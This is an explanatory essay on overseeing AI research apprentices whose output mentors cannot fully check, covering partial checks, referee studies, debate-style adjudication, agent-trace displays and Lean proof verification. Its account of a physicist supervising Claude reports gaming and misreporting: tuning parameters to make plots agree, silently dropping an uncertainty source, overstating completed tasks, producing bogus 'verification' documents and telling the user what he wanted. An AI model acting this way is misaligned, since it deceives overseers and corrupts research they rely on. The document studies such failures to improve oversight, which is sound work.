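# How human mentors can oversee AI research apprentices whose work they cannot check

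## What it means for a mentor to be unable to check the work

AI systems can now carry out much of a research project, from choosing a method to writing the paper. The people who direct them must decide which results to accept, often without the knowledge or time to check the work themselves. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had written on 372 problems. The company withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the cause was a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and the construction that two dependent papers used.

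TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Around 45% of the papers came with code for checking proofs by computer. For the rest, OpenAI warned in notes quoted in the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". By 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, consider a normal number for frontier mathematics.

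The mentor is the person who sets a research task, accepts or rejects the result, and answers for it. The apprentice is an AI system that carries out a substantial part of the project under the mentor. A typical mentor might be a biologist who gives an AI system a data set, reads its analysis, and puts her name on the paper. The analogy with a human apprentice is loose, because a new doctoral student is usually slower than the supervisor and knows less, whereas an AI apprentice may be much faster and may know more.

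OpenAI and its readers shared the mentor's duties in the October release. OpenAI set the tasks. In August it had said of some earlier results, "We take responsibility for the correctness of these results", in a statement to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). But it published the October papers at different stages of verification, so a mathematician who wants to build on one has to decide whether to accept it, which is part of the mentor's job.

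### Why a mentor cannot check

The most familiar reason is lack of expertise. One of the October manuscripts concerns Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which is the question of whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, if the equation has a solution in fractions. The proof is 62 pages long. Leech and colleagues point out that it depends on two other new results from the same release that nobody had yet confirmed. One of those is about elliptic curves, so a mentor who knows the theory of computation well could still be unable to follow it. Even knowing the problem may not be enough. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in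 the bin.

A mentor may also have the expertise but lack the time. Suppose a specialist needs 40 hours to read one manuscript carefully, which is probably too low for a 199-page proof. Reading 722 manuscripts would then take 28,880 hours, or more than 14 years of full-time work. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), citing a report in The Verge, also says mathematicians will need years to make sense of the release. Machine learning has the same problem on a smaller scale. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FARS that produced 100 papers in 228 hours, or about one every 2.3 hours, so someone able to check any one of them would still fall behind within the first day.

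Sometimes the mentor has no usable test for the work. Hall explains in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but to check a predicted protein function, somebody has to build the protein and try it in a living system. The mentor may have no laboratory in which to do this. In other cases, the apprentice's developers have not released what a test would need. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 working research systems and found that 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) or the execution records needed to reproduce a run. And for some questions, such as whether a line of research deserves the next five years of a laboratory's budget, no experiment could give an answer before the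 mentor has to decide.

These reasons have different remedies. A mentor who lacks the expertise can ask a specialist, and one who lacks the time can bring in more readers or choose which results to read. These remedies do little for a mentor who has no test to run.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A crisp task has clear criteria of success, on which experts reliably agree. One example is finding whole numbers x and y such that y² = x³ − 2. The pair x = 3, y = 5 is a solution, since 25 = 27 − 2. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well, as when judging whether a research idea is original enough to pursue. Kong and colleagues note that AI-generated ideas can look promising and then weaken once someone implements them, so even a confident first judgement may not last.

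Ding and colleagues saw the difference in their own audit. They had a second person code the same research systems to test their coding. The two coders agreed more often about what a system's developers had released, which is close to a matter of fact, than about how the developers had checked for novelty or how much autonomy the system had.

Whether a task is crisp is separate from whether a given mentor can check it. The withdrawn manuscripts belonged to a crisp task, since all mathematicians agree that a fatal sign error invalidates a proof, but their readers needed someone to find the error. With a fuzzy task, a mentor can read and understand all of the apprentice's work, and a colleague can still reach the opposite verdict for good reasons.

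### What a mentor may want from a result

The obvious thing to want is that the result is correct: the proof has no gap, or the measured effect is real.

A correct result may still fail to answer the question asked. By Leech and colleagues' count, the October papers present full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27%. A proof of a special case can be flawless and still leave the mentor's question open. This kind of mismatch is harder to notice in computational work. Kong and colleagues cite generated code that runs but implements the wrong algorithm. Such code finishes without an error message, and its output looks like a result, though it comes from a method other than the one in the paper.

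A mentor may also want someone to understand the result. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, argues that if the relevant mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 groups of papers, they could use them to do many new things, some with practical value. He makes an exception for people who are happy to leave the understanding and applying to AI models as well. The paper that Lee's colleague could not read may be correct, but he would still have learned nothing from it about his favourite problem.

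A mentor needs different evidence to know that the work is correct, to know that it answers the original question, and to understand it, and can easily mistake one kind of evidence for another. Even a perfect check of correctness doesn't show whether the apprentice changed the question along the way. A clear explanation may make the mentor feel they understand the work and still contain a sign error.

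### When checking is easier than producing

Mentors can oversee work they could not have done themselves largely because checking a result is often easier than producing it. The apprentice has to try many approaches, most of which fail, while the mentor only has to check the one the apprentice settles on. For the equation above, finding a solution may take some trial and error, but confirming that x = 3 and y = 5 work takes one line of arithmetic.

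The mentor can lose this advantage if the apprentice instead reports that some other polynomial equation, perhaps one with many unknowns, has no solution in whole numbers. The mentor then has no numbers to plug in, only an argument that has to cover infinitely many cases. Some families of equations have procedures that settle the question, but mathematicians have known since 1970 that no single algorithm can settle it for all polynomial equations, so the mentor cannot count on having a procedure for the equation at hand. Counterexamples, which refute a general claim with a single case, are often, though not always, easy for a reader to check. They made up only 78 of the 372 results (21%) in the October release, by the count of Leech and colleagues.

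Length also makes checking harder. To accept a 199-page proof, a reader has to be satisfied with every step the conclusion needs, and any of those steps could contain an error. The problem is worse when papers depend on each other, as in the October withdrawals, when one error led to the withdrawal of three papers. If a result needs three manuscripts, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%.

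Checking also takes longer relative to producing the work, even where the checking itself takes as much effort as before. When a mathematician spent a year on a proof and a referee spent a week checking it, the check added about a fiftieth to the total time. If an apprentice produces the proof in three hours and the referee still needs a 40-hour week, checking takes about 13 times as long as producing.

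### Miss rates and false alarm rates

An imperfect check has a miss rate, the share of wrong results it lets through, and a false alarm rate, the share of correct results it rejects.

Take 100 results from an apprentice, of which 30 are wrong, and a check with a false alarm rate of 10%. Of the 70 right results the check rejects 7 and passes 63. What happens to the 30 wrong ones depends on the miss rate:

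| Miss rate | Right results accepted | Wrong results accepted | All accepted | Share of accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63 | 6 | 69 | about 9% |
| 60% | 63 | 18 | 81 | about 22% |
| 100% | 63 | 30 | 93 | about 32% |

The last row describes a useless check, and the mentor who relies on it ends up slightly worse off than one who accepts everything, because the check has thrown out 7 right results and caught nothing. In general, if w is the share of results that are wrong, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

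wm / (wm + (1 − w)(1 − f)).

A check improves on accepting everything only if its miss rate, m, is less than 1 − f, where f is its false alarm rate. If the false alarm rate is 10%, the miss rate must be below 90%.

The formula also shows that a mentor cannot judge a check without some idea of how often the apprentice errs. With the same false alarm rate of 10% and miss rate of 20%, about 2% of accepted results are wrong if the apprentice errs in 10 cases out of 100, and 25% are wrong if it errs in 60.

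An error rate of 30% is plausible for hard problems. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model in the second round of First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics, solved six or seven of ten problems in June 2026. Models have improved since then, and ten problems is a small sample. We can infer little about the error rate of the October release from the three withdrawals among 722 manuscripts, because they reflect only the errors that somebody found. If the people checking the manuscripts on the first day missed 90% of the faulty ones, finding three would mean there were about thirty in all.

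The miss rate is the hard number to get because measuring it requires a set of results already known to be wrong. These must resemble the apprentice's real errors, and training for approval may have made those errors the kind that reviewers overlook.

### Checking as a bottleneck

The best figures on how much of this burden scientists already carry come from a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, part of *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said their main research bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

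That backlog is mostly a shortage of tests, and some of it would exist even if people had come up with the hypotheses. The survey's figures on verification are more relevant to mentors. Codreanu told Hall that, of the scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three quarters. By the scientists' own estimates, then, they still save time after checking. The respondents came from online panels, which may have over-represented frequent users of AI.

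How much people check work is a separate question from how much checking it needs. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists, counted how often they followed up with ChatGPT to ask for clarification, checking or revision. They did so after about one request in three, and within the same kind of task they did it more often when the request called for greater expertise. It makes sense to give those requests more attention. The count excludes checking outside the chat, so the scientists may have checked some of the other answers elsewhere.

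A mentor who cannot check a result in full may still have grounds for accepting or rejecting it:

- partial checks, which test some parts or consequences of a result without following every step;
- machine-checked proof, where software goes through every logical step, along with a separate comparison between the statement it checked and the one the mentor meant;
- replication with new data or a new experiment, and held-out tests on data that the apprentice did not have while developing the method;
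- debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge;
- trust earned in stages, where the apprentice's record on work the mentor can check determines how much other work the mentor accepts.

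## Partial checks: what a mentor can test without following every step

A partial check is a test that a correct result must pass but a wrong one may pass too. If the apprentice's result fails and the mentor ran the test properly, the result is wrong. Passing is some evidence that the result is correct, and the evidence is stronger when the check has a lower miss rate, meaning that a smaller share of wrong results pass it.

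### The main kinds of partial check

Suppose a mentor asks how fast an object is moving after falling for a time t through air, where the air resistance is k times the speed. The object has mass m, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The apprentice answers

v = gt / (1 + kt/m).

The mentor cannot derive the formula but can test it. The units are right, because gt is a speed and kt/m is a pure number. Without air, k is zero and the formula becomes v = gt, the textbook result. After a long time, the formula correctly approaches mg/k, the speed at which air resistance balances the object's weight.

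The formula is still wrong, and the mentor can show this with a spreadsheet that follows the fall in steps of a hundredth of a second, adding the speed gained from gravity and subtracting the speed lost to resistance. If m/k is one second, the spreadsheet gives about 6.2 metres per second after the first second, and the formula gives 4.9. A separate derivation using calculus gives v = (mg/k)(1 − e^(−kt/m)), which agrees with the spreadsheet.

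The first three tests missed the error because the two formulas have the same units and coincide at both extremes. A mentor who treated the tests as independent and multiplied their miss rates would have been far too confident. Recomputation and rederivation would both miss a wrong assumption about air resistance. If it really grows with the square of the speed, the spreadsheet and the calculus will give the same wrong answer.

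Tests this simple sometimes expose errors in research-level work. The second round of the mathematics test First Proof, in June 2026, included a problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes. One AI-written solution stated two inequalities on its first page. A referee noticed that doubling every length multiplies one side of each inequality by 16 and the other by 32, so neither can hold at every size.

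Checking a citation takes even less calculation. Another solution to the same problem quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier paper contains no such theorem.

A mentor can also ask the apprentice to write out a skipped step. The First Proof referees repeatedly saw solutions that covered the routine parts in great detail but gave little detail on the hardest one, sometimes with a remark that it followed from "standard arguments". However, the apprentice's answer is more work that somebody has to judge.

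### A physicist supervises Claude

Matthew Schwartz, a professor of physics at Harvard, used nearly all of these checks in December 2025, when he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in theoretical physics. Anthropic published his account in March 2026. He chose the kind of problem he gives second-year graduate students, with established methods and a clear endpoint, and he was confident he could solve it himself. The C-parameter is a number that describes the shape of the spray of debris when electrons and positrons collide. The standard approximations break down at one point in its distribution, the Sudakov shoulder, and the project was to repair the prediction there.

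Schwartz allowed himself only text prompts. He could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, though he could paste in work by GPT and Gemini. Claude, GPT and Gemini drew up a plan of 102 tasks, and after three days Claude had finished 65 of them and written a 20-page draft. The project took two weeks, over 110 drafts and more than 40 hours of computing on his own machine. He estimates he would have needed three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student.

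Schwartz caught the first problems without using any physics. When Claude declared the first stage finished, he counted the tasks and found that it had done only 7 of 14. He also had Claude compare each section of the draft with its own notes, which often turned up formulas that didn't match.

Schwartz found worse problems when he read the draft closely. When he questioned a term containing ln(3), Claude admitted that it had been masking a problem, and he found that it had been adjusting parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for the error. After a few more days of corrections, Claude could find no further mistakes when asked. It then produced a plot with an uncertainty band that looked excellent. Schwartz had told it to vary three sources of uncertainty, but it had dropped one because the variations seemed too large, then smoothed the curve. Schwartz then concluded that he would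 have to check every step himself.

The most serious error was in the factorization formula, which splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. Everything later in the paper depended on it. Claude had carried the formula over from a different physical system without adapting it, and because the formula looked natural, even Schwartz missed the error at first. He needed hours to confirm what was wrong, and Claude then fixed it after a two-sentence prompt.

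Schwartz also had to name the standard tests in his field, such as whether the result reduces to the known approximation in the appropriate limit. Claude ran each in about five minutes, and each exposed bugs. But wrong code could still pass a test. One piece of code used a simplified formula with the wrong physics, yet it gave the right answer when a certain factor equalled 1, because any formula of that form would. When Schwartz asked for a check against the known approximation, Claude several times produced "verification" documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper.

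To get second derivations, he had GPT and Gemini go over Claude's calculations. They caught errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral. But he found a few places where all three models had missed the same terms. Correlated errors like these weaken any cross-check between models.

A mentor without Schwartz's training could have counted the tasks and compared the draft with the notes. Such a mentor might also have discovered the altered plot by asking for a list of every change to the curve, but would have had little reason to ask, because the plot looked the way a mentor would hope. The correct version in the published paper looks similar. The mentor would very probably not have caught the error in the factorization formula or noticed the terms that all three models missed. Persistent questioning would not have made up for the lack of training. Schwartz found that if he pressed Claude for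 long enough, it would give him the answer he seemed to want, so he needed to know when to stop.

Claude Opus 4.5 is now an old model, and its successors may make fewer of these mistakes. The case was also easy for the mentor, who could have done all the work himself and eventually checked all of it.

### What expert referees found in First Proof

First Proof gives AI systems problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. The first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading, and some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. For the second round, the organisers recruited 30 specialists and ran the systems themselves for up to 24 hours without human help. Each of the ten problems had a human proof of at most eight pages. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. The editors then rated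 it as essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject, with the first two counting as a pass.

The best system, ProofCouncil, gave passing solutions to six of the ten problems. Its developers, mostly at ETH Zurich, built it around ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with other models vetting and improving the answers. It submitted nothing on one problem because of a technical fault, and the organisers think it would plausibly have solved that one. Together, the four systems gave passing solutions to seven problems. Of the 39 solutions submitted, 17 passed.

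Some of the failures were easy to reject because the solutions were explicitly incomplete. Others were presented as full proofs. The clearest example of a hidden error comes from a problem about whether a randomly fluctuating process can have more than one long-run equilibrium. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only *almost* everywhere, meaning there may be exceptions on a set of measure zero. For example, almost every real number is irrational, but the rational numbers are exceptions. Such exceptions can be decisive. This step was labeled the "key point" in the solution, and Abouzaid and colleagues judge that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error.

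Even a specialist who finds a gap in a proof may not be able to tell whether the result is wrong. One solution about matroids, which are abstract structures that generalise linear independence, relied on a supposed fact from the literature. Of the two works it cited for this fact, one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true, spent a long time considering how to prove it, and debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions.

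Good writing would have been little help to a mentor judging whether a solution was correct. One rejected solution to the matroid problem was generally clear until the crucial step, which it covered in a single vague paragraph. A solution to another problem was essentially flawless, but a referee found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

The referee reports provide enough information to estimate roughly how well citation checks alone would have worked. At least ten of the 22 failed solutions contained a wrong or irrelevant citation, as did at least three of the 17 that passed. A mentor who rejected every solution with a bad citation would have missed about 55% of the failed solutions and wrongly rejected about 18% of the passing ones. That is much better than accepting everything, though experts did the checking here. A citation check is only loosely a partial check, since a correct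 proof can credit the wrong paper.

Later models do better. In the third round, whose results First Proof (2026) published on 14 October, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved seven. The other three systems solved four, three and none. Every problem was solved by at least one system. The cross-checking inside ProofCouncil seems to have helped, but ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra's. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling the two rounds into a single success rate because the problems and the scoring had changed.

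One change that matters to mentors is that a wrong solution could now receive a negative score, while a blank or an admitted partial result received zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) records that Siege, a system built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to submit solutions to five problems. This saved the referees some reading, but only three of the five solutions it did submit were correct. Citations had improved but were still unreliable. The referees found them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's.

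### Judging a solution by what it helps to solve

A mentor who cannot assess a solution directly might be able to assess its consequences. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, start from the idea that a correct solution should contain a method that also works on similar questions. They take a hard question, a candidate solution and one or two related questions with known answers. An AI model, the solver, reads the candidate and then tries the related questions many times. The candidate's score is the solver's average success rate:

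U = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n,

where pᵢ is the share of attempts at related question i that the solver gets right. If it succeeds in 60% of its attempts at one question and 40% at another, the candidate scores 0.5.

One example asks for a number attached to an algebraic structure called D₈. The correct answer is 11,504. One wrong solution begins well, then counts the wrong kind of object and gets 170. A related question asks for the same quantity for a different structure, E₇, where the answer is known. A solver that imitates the wrong solution will tend to count the wrong objects there too, and the mentor can catch the error by comparing its answer with the known one.

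Son and colleagues tested the method on 70 research-level questions written by mathematicians, with 122 related questions. Each original question had one expert solution and nine AI-written ones, four correct and five wrong. They compared the method with asking the same AI model to grade each solution directly. With GPT-OSS-120B, the top-ranked solution was correct 67.2% of the time under direct grading and 76.3% under the method. Picking at random would have succeeded about half the time. The advantage was largest on questions the model could almost never solve itself, which are the ones a mentor most needs help with.

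The method is also much stricter. With a larger model, Qwen3-235B, direct grading gave 53% of the wrong solutions an above-average score, compared with at most 14% under the new method. But the share of correct AI-written solutions with above-average scores also fell, from 90% to 52%. Suppose a mentor has 100 results, 30 of them wrong, and accepts those that score above average. The mentor would accept 63 right results and about 16 wrong ones with direct grading, and about 36 right ones and 4 wrong ones with the new method. The share of errors among accepted results would halve, from about 20% to 10%, but the mentor would lose nearly half of the right results.

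To see where the difference came from, Son and colleagues examined 112 wrong solutions that scored above average under direct grading but below average under the new method. Of these, 71% left out steps that a reader would need to reconstruct the argument, and a solver cannot learn much from a missing step, however confident the surrounding prose. The solutions also rested a key claim on a named result without deriving it or stating its conditions in 31% of cases. The First Proof referees complained about much the same faults.

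The main expense is finding suitable related questions, and the researchers paid about $600 for each package of question, variants and solutions. AI-written variants also gave good results, though in that test the researchers relied on agreement between AI models to judge which answers were correct. The solver must be unable to answer the related questions alone but able to answer them with help, or it learns nothing useful from a candidate solution. On easier, contest-level problems, direct grading did better, at 93.5% against 85.6%. Because the method rewards a transferable approach, a solution with the right approach and one arithmetic slip could still score well. The questions all had short final answers that a program could compare, which many proofs and most experiments lack.

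### Ruling on one alleged error at a time

Confirming an error is often easier than finding it. Son and colleagues give an example from a wrong solution about trees (networks without loops). According to the solution, one can build any tree on n numbered points by adding point n to a smaller tree in one of two ways, both of which leave point n with one or two links. Someone who understands nothing else in the solution can refute this with a four-point tree in which point 4 is linked to the other three.

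Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a procedure for such cases in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*. One AI model writes a question and answers it. A second model may attack the question as ill-posed or the answer as wrong, and if the attack succeeds, the question is dropped. Otherwise the second model answers the question, and the first either accepts that answer or alleges a specific error, with evidence such as a counterexample. The two may argue over the allegation for up to five turns each. A panel of other models then votes, and if the vote is not unanimous, people decide. They rule only on the alleged error and may leave it unresolved. Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge similarly narrows a dispute to one point.

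Marro and colleagues ran this with eight models of very different strength. The models wrote 352 questions across 44 areas of mathematics, which produced 2,464 pairs of question and answer. The human rulings took about 90 hours, or just over two minutes per pair. The resulting ranking matched the models' ranking on established mathematics contests fairly closely, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.85.

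The researchers also had each of the eight models rule on disputes that people had decided, and the models agreed with the people in 87% to 93% of cases. GPT-3.5, by far the weakest model, agreed in 93%, although it had written a valid question in only 8 of the 44 areas. This suggests that a judge can rule on a narrow claim about work far beyond its ability. The human adjudicators all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, but they could use AI tools and skip questions outside their competence, so the agreement rates may somewhat overstate how well the models judge.

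The agreement rates apply only to errors that a model alleged. If no critic notices an error, nobody rules on it and the answer stands, so the experiment does not measure how often the whole procedure misses errors. With the solution that confused "everywhere" with "almost everywhere", for example, even a non-specialist could probably find the word "almost" in the cited theorem once a critic had pointed to it, but knowing to look there is hard. Marro and colleagues accept that better critics may later find errors in answers that survive today's. They also limit the method to fields where a wrong answer contains some local, checkable sign of its error, which would exclude many fuzzy tasks.

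### Whether seeing the apprentice's steps helps

Many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) show a record of what they did so that users can look for mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well this works, each with 12 participants. The participants worked at a large technology company and used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent searches the web.

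One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer, most often because the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three of the participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the displays, so the exact gaps mean little, but the participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent had followed a reasonable process, much like the one they would have used. The flowchart mostly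 showed the agent's plan, and an agent can make mistakes while carrying out a sensible plan.

In the third study, the researchers compared the ordinary display with a new one that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full record. Participants who correctly identified an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display, down from 271. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77%. The published figures imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, a miss rate of 46%. The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer correct answers.

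Average confidence did rise among participants who accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The researchers suspect that green ticks in the display contributed, because one appeared beside any requirement that the agent itself had recorded as met.

These were small studies of everyday web searches, and a specialist reading an apprentice's research might do better. But the participants could repeat the searches themselves in a browser, whereas a mentor who lacks the expertise or equipment for a research project cannot repeat it. Some participants checked the arithmetic, found it correct, and missed an error elsewhere in the task.

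## Machine-checked proof: what acceptance by a proof assistant establishes

In mathematics, a mentor can ask for more than partial checks, because an apprentice can write its proof as code and have software called a proof assistant check every step. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, with Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proofs. According to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems.

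### How the kernel checks a proof

A theorem in Lean has a formal statement and a proof. Lean treats the statement as a type and the proof as an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "natural number". The kernel, a small program inside Lean, works out the type of the proof and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement.

Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, give an example much like this one:

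```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line states that, for any propositions p and q, if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. The name h stands for a proof of "p and q". The second line is the proof term, which the kernel checks. The kernel checks that h.right is a proof of q, the right side of "p and q", and that h.left is a proof of p, the left side. And.intro combines two proofs into a proof of both propositions, in the order given, so the whole term is a proof of "q and p", which matches the statement. If the apprentice had put h.left first, the term would have been a proof of "p and q", and the kernel would have rejected it.

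The kernel has to calculate to check some steps. A number n is odd if there is a natural number k with n = 2k + 1, so a proof that 3 is odd can supply k = 1. The kernel computes 2 × 1 + 1, gets 3, and accepts the proof. If the proof supplied k = 2, the kernel would get 5 and reject it.

The kernel checks longer proofs the same way. When a proof uses an earlier theorem, the kernel checks that the theorem's conditions hold and that its conclusion is exactly what the next step needs. It would have rejected the First Proof solution that confused "everywhere" with "almost everywhere", because the two versions of the theorem are different types.

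People rarely write long proof terms by hand. They use tactics, programs that search for a proof and build the term, or leave the work to an AI model. Neither has to be reliable, because the kernel checks the finished term the same way whatever produced it. Lean's official kernel has about 8,000 lines of code, according to Freer and Subramanian. A mentor who trusts that code and the proof's axioms can accept a proof of any length without following it.

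Rejection establishes much less than acceptance. It means that the code is not a complete proof of the statement, which could be because the theorem is false or because a correct argument contains a trivial slip. The lack of a machine-checked proof is even weaker evidence of a mistake. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew lacked Lean code, but so did more than half of the October release.

Acceptance also applies only to the proof the kernel checked. In December 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major conjecture about four-dimensional spheres, by two different routes. Only one route came with a Lean proof. Morrison, who helped develop the theory behind the other route, joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that without a Lean proof "maybe it is nonsense". The Lean proof settles the conjecture even if the other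 route is wrong, but a mentor who wants to reuse the unchecked route's methods still needs another reason to trust them.

### From the Kepler conjecture to Fermat's Last Theorem

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined a long written argument with extensive computer calculations. After several years, the referees said they were 99% certain that the proof was correct but could not certify all of it. Hales and his collaborators then wrote a formal proof of about 500,000 lines, which took about 20 work-years. Bailey (2026) also uses this example in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*.

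Autoformalisation, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematics into a proof assistant's language, has made formal proofs much faster to produce. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995, after a reviewer had exposed a serious gap in his 1993 version. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents formalised a version of this proof in 11 days, and Anthropic announced the result on 4 September. The formal proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

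That is more than a million lines a day, compared with about 25,000 lines per work-year for the Kepler proof. The comparison is rough, since Claude later estimated that about a fifth of the lines in its proof files duplicated others in the project.

The agents made plenty of mistakes. About an hour and a half before the project finished, one realised that it had cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation and so approved a false lemma. If nobody had noticed, the agents could have wasted time trying to prove the lemma, but a sound kernel would have rejected every attempt. A missing case would also have blocked the final proof. The agents' main argument covers only prime exponents of 17 and above, so they used an earlier formalisation by other mathematicians for the smaller odd primes.

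Kevin Buzzard leads a separate project at Imperial College London to formalise a more modern proof of the theorem. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post, he writes that the Anthropic proof "tells us essentially nothing" mathematically, because he was already 99.9% sure the theorem's proof was sound. He was excited that AI could now formalise thousands of pages of published mathematics, because it may soon do the same for new research as it appears. A mentor could then ask for a machine-checkable proof with each paper.

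### Four questions to ask about a checked proof

In November 2026 Buzzard set out four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it. They appear in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Which axioms does the proof use?
4. Do independent kernels accept it too?

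A kernel cannot settle the first question, because the code contains only the statement the apprentice wrote, not the one the mentor had in mind. The other three can mostly be answered mechanically, but Buzzard wrote that for many of the papers in OpenAI's October release, nobody had yet gone through all four. He had no reason to expect any of the papers to fail.

#### Whether the code compiles

To compile a Lean project, a computer reads the source code, builds the proof terms and sends them to the kernel, which is easy for a small project. Buzzard first tried to compile the Fermat proof on his own machine, but the machine ran out of memory. He had used a sandbox (an isolated environment) in case the AI-written code did something harmful, such as deleting his files. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine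 with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. Anthropic reports that a clean build took 5 hours 52 minutes on 96 cores, or about 563 core-hours. An eight-core computer would need about three days, even if it had enough memory, so few mentors could repeat this check themselves.

A mentor also needs to know whether anyone has compiled the whole proof together. Prove2Me, the platform Claude's agents used, compiled each theorem separately and assumed the lemmas it relied on, so in principle two lemmas could each pass by relying on the other. When the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, one agent therefore told the team to describe it only as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team recompiled every theorem the next morning and built the whole proof as a single project the day after that.

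Lean code that compiles today may not compile under a later release. Moving the Fermat proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, meant changing 7,620 of its 29,511 proof files. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes the same problem on a small scale. The site's owners applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind their own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26, but two files no longer compiled under the newest release. A mentor should ask which versions the apprentice used before treating a failed build as a sign of a bad proof.

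#### Which axioms the proof uses

An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Most of Mathlib relies on three. The first treats logically equivalent propositions as equal. The second lets mathematicians build new objects by treating certain old ones as equal, as when they build the integers from pairs of natural numbers. The third, a form of the axiom of choice, provides an element of any non-empty type without specifying which one.

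Lean also lets users declare their own axioms with almost no restrictions, as Lean's *Axioms* explains. An apprentice stuck on a difficult lemma could declare it as an axiom, and everything that depended on it would still compile. It could also put the placeholder "sorry" in place of the proof, which Lean treats as an axiom. If the gap is in an earlier theorem, the editor will still show the final theorem as proved. The mentor can find either kind of gap with one command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used in earlier theorems.

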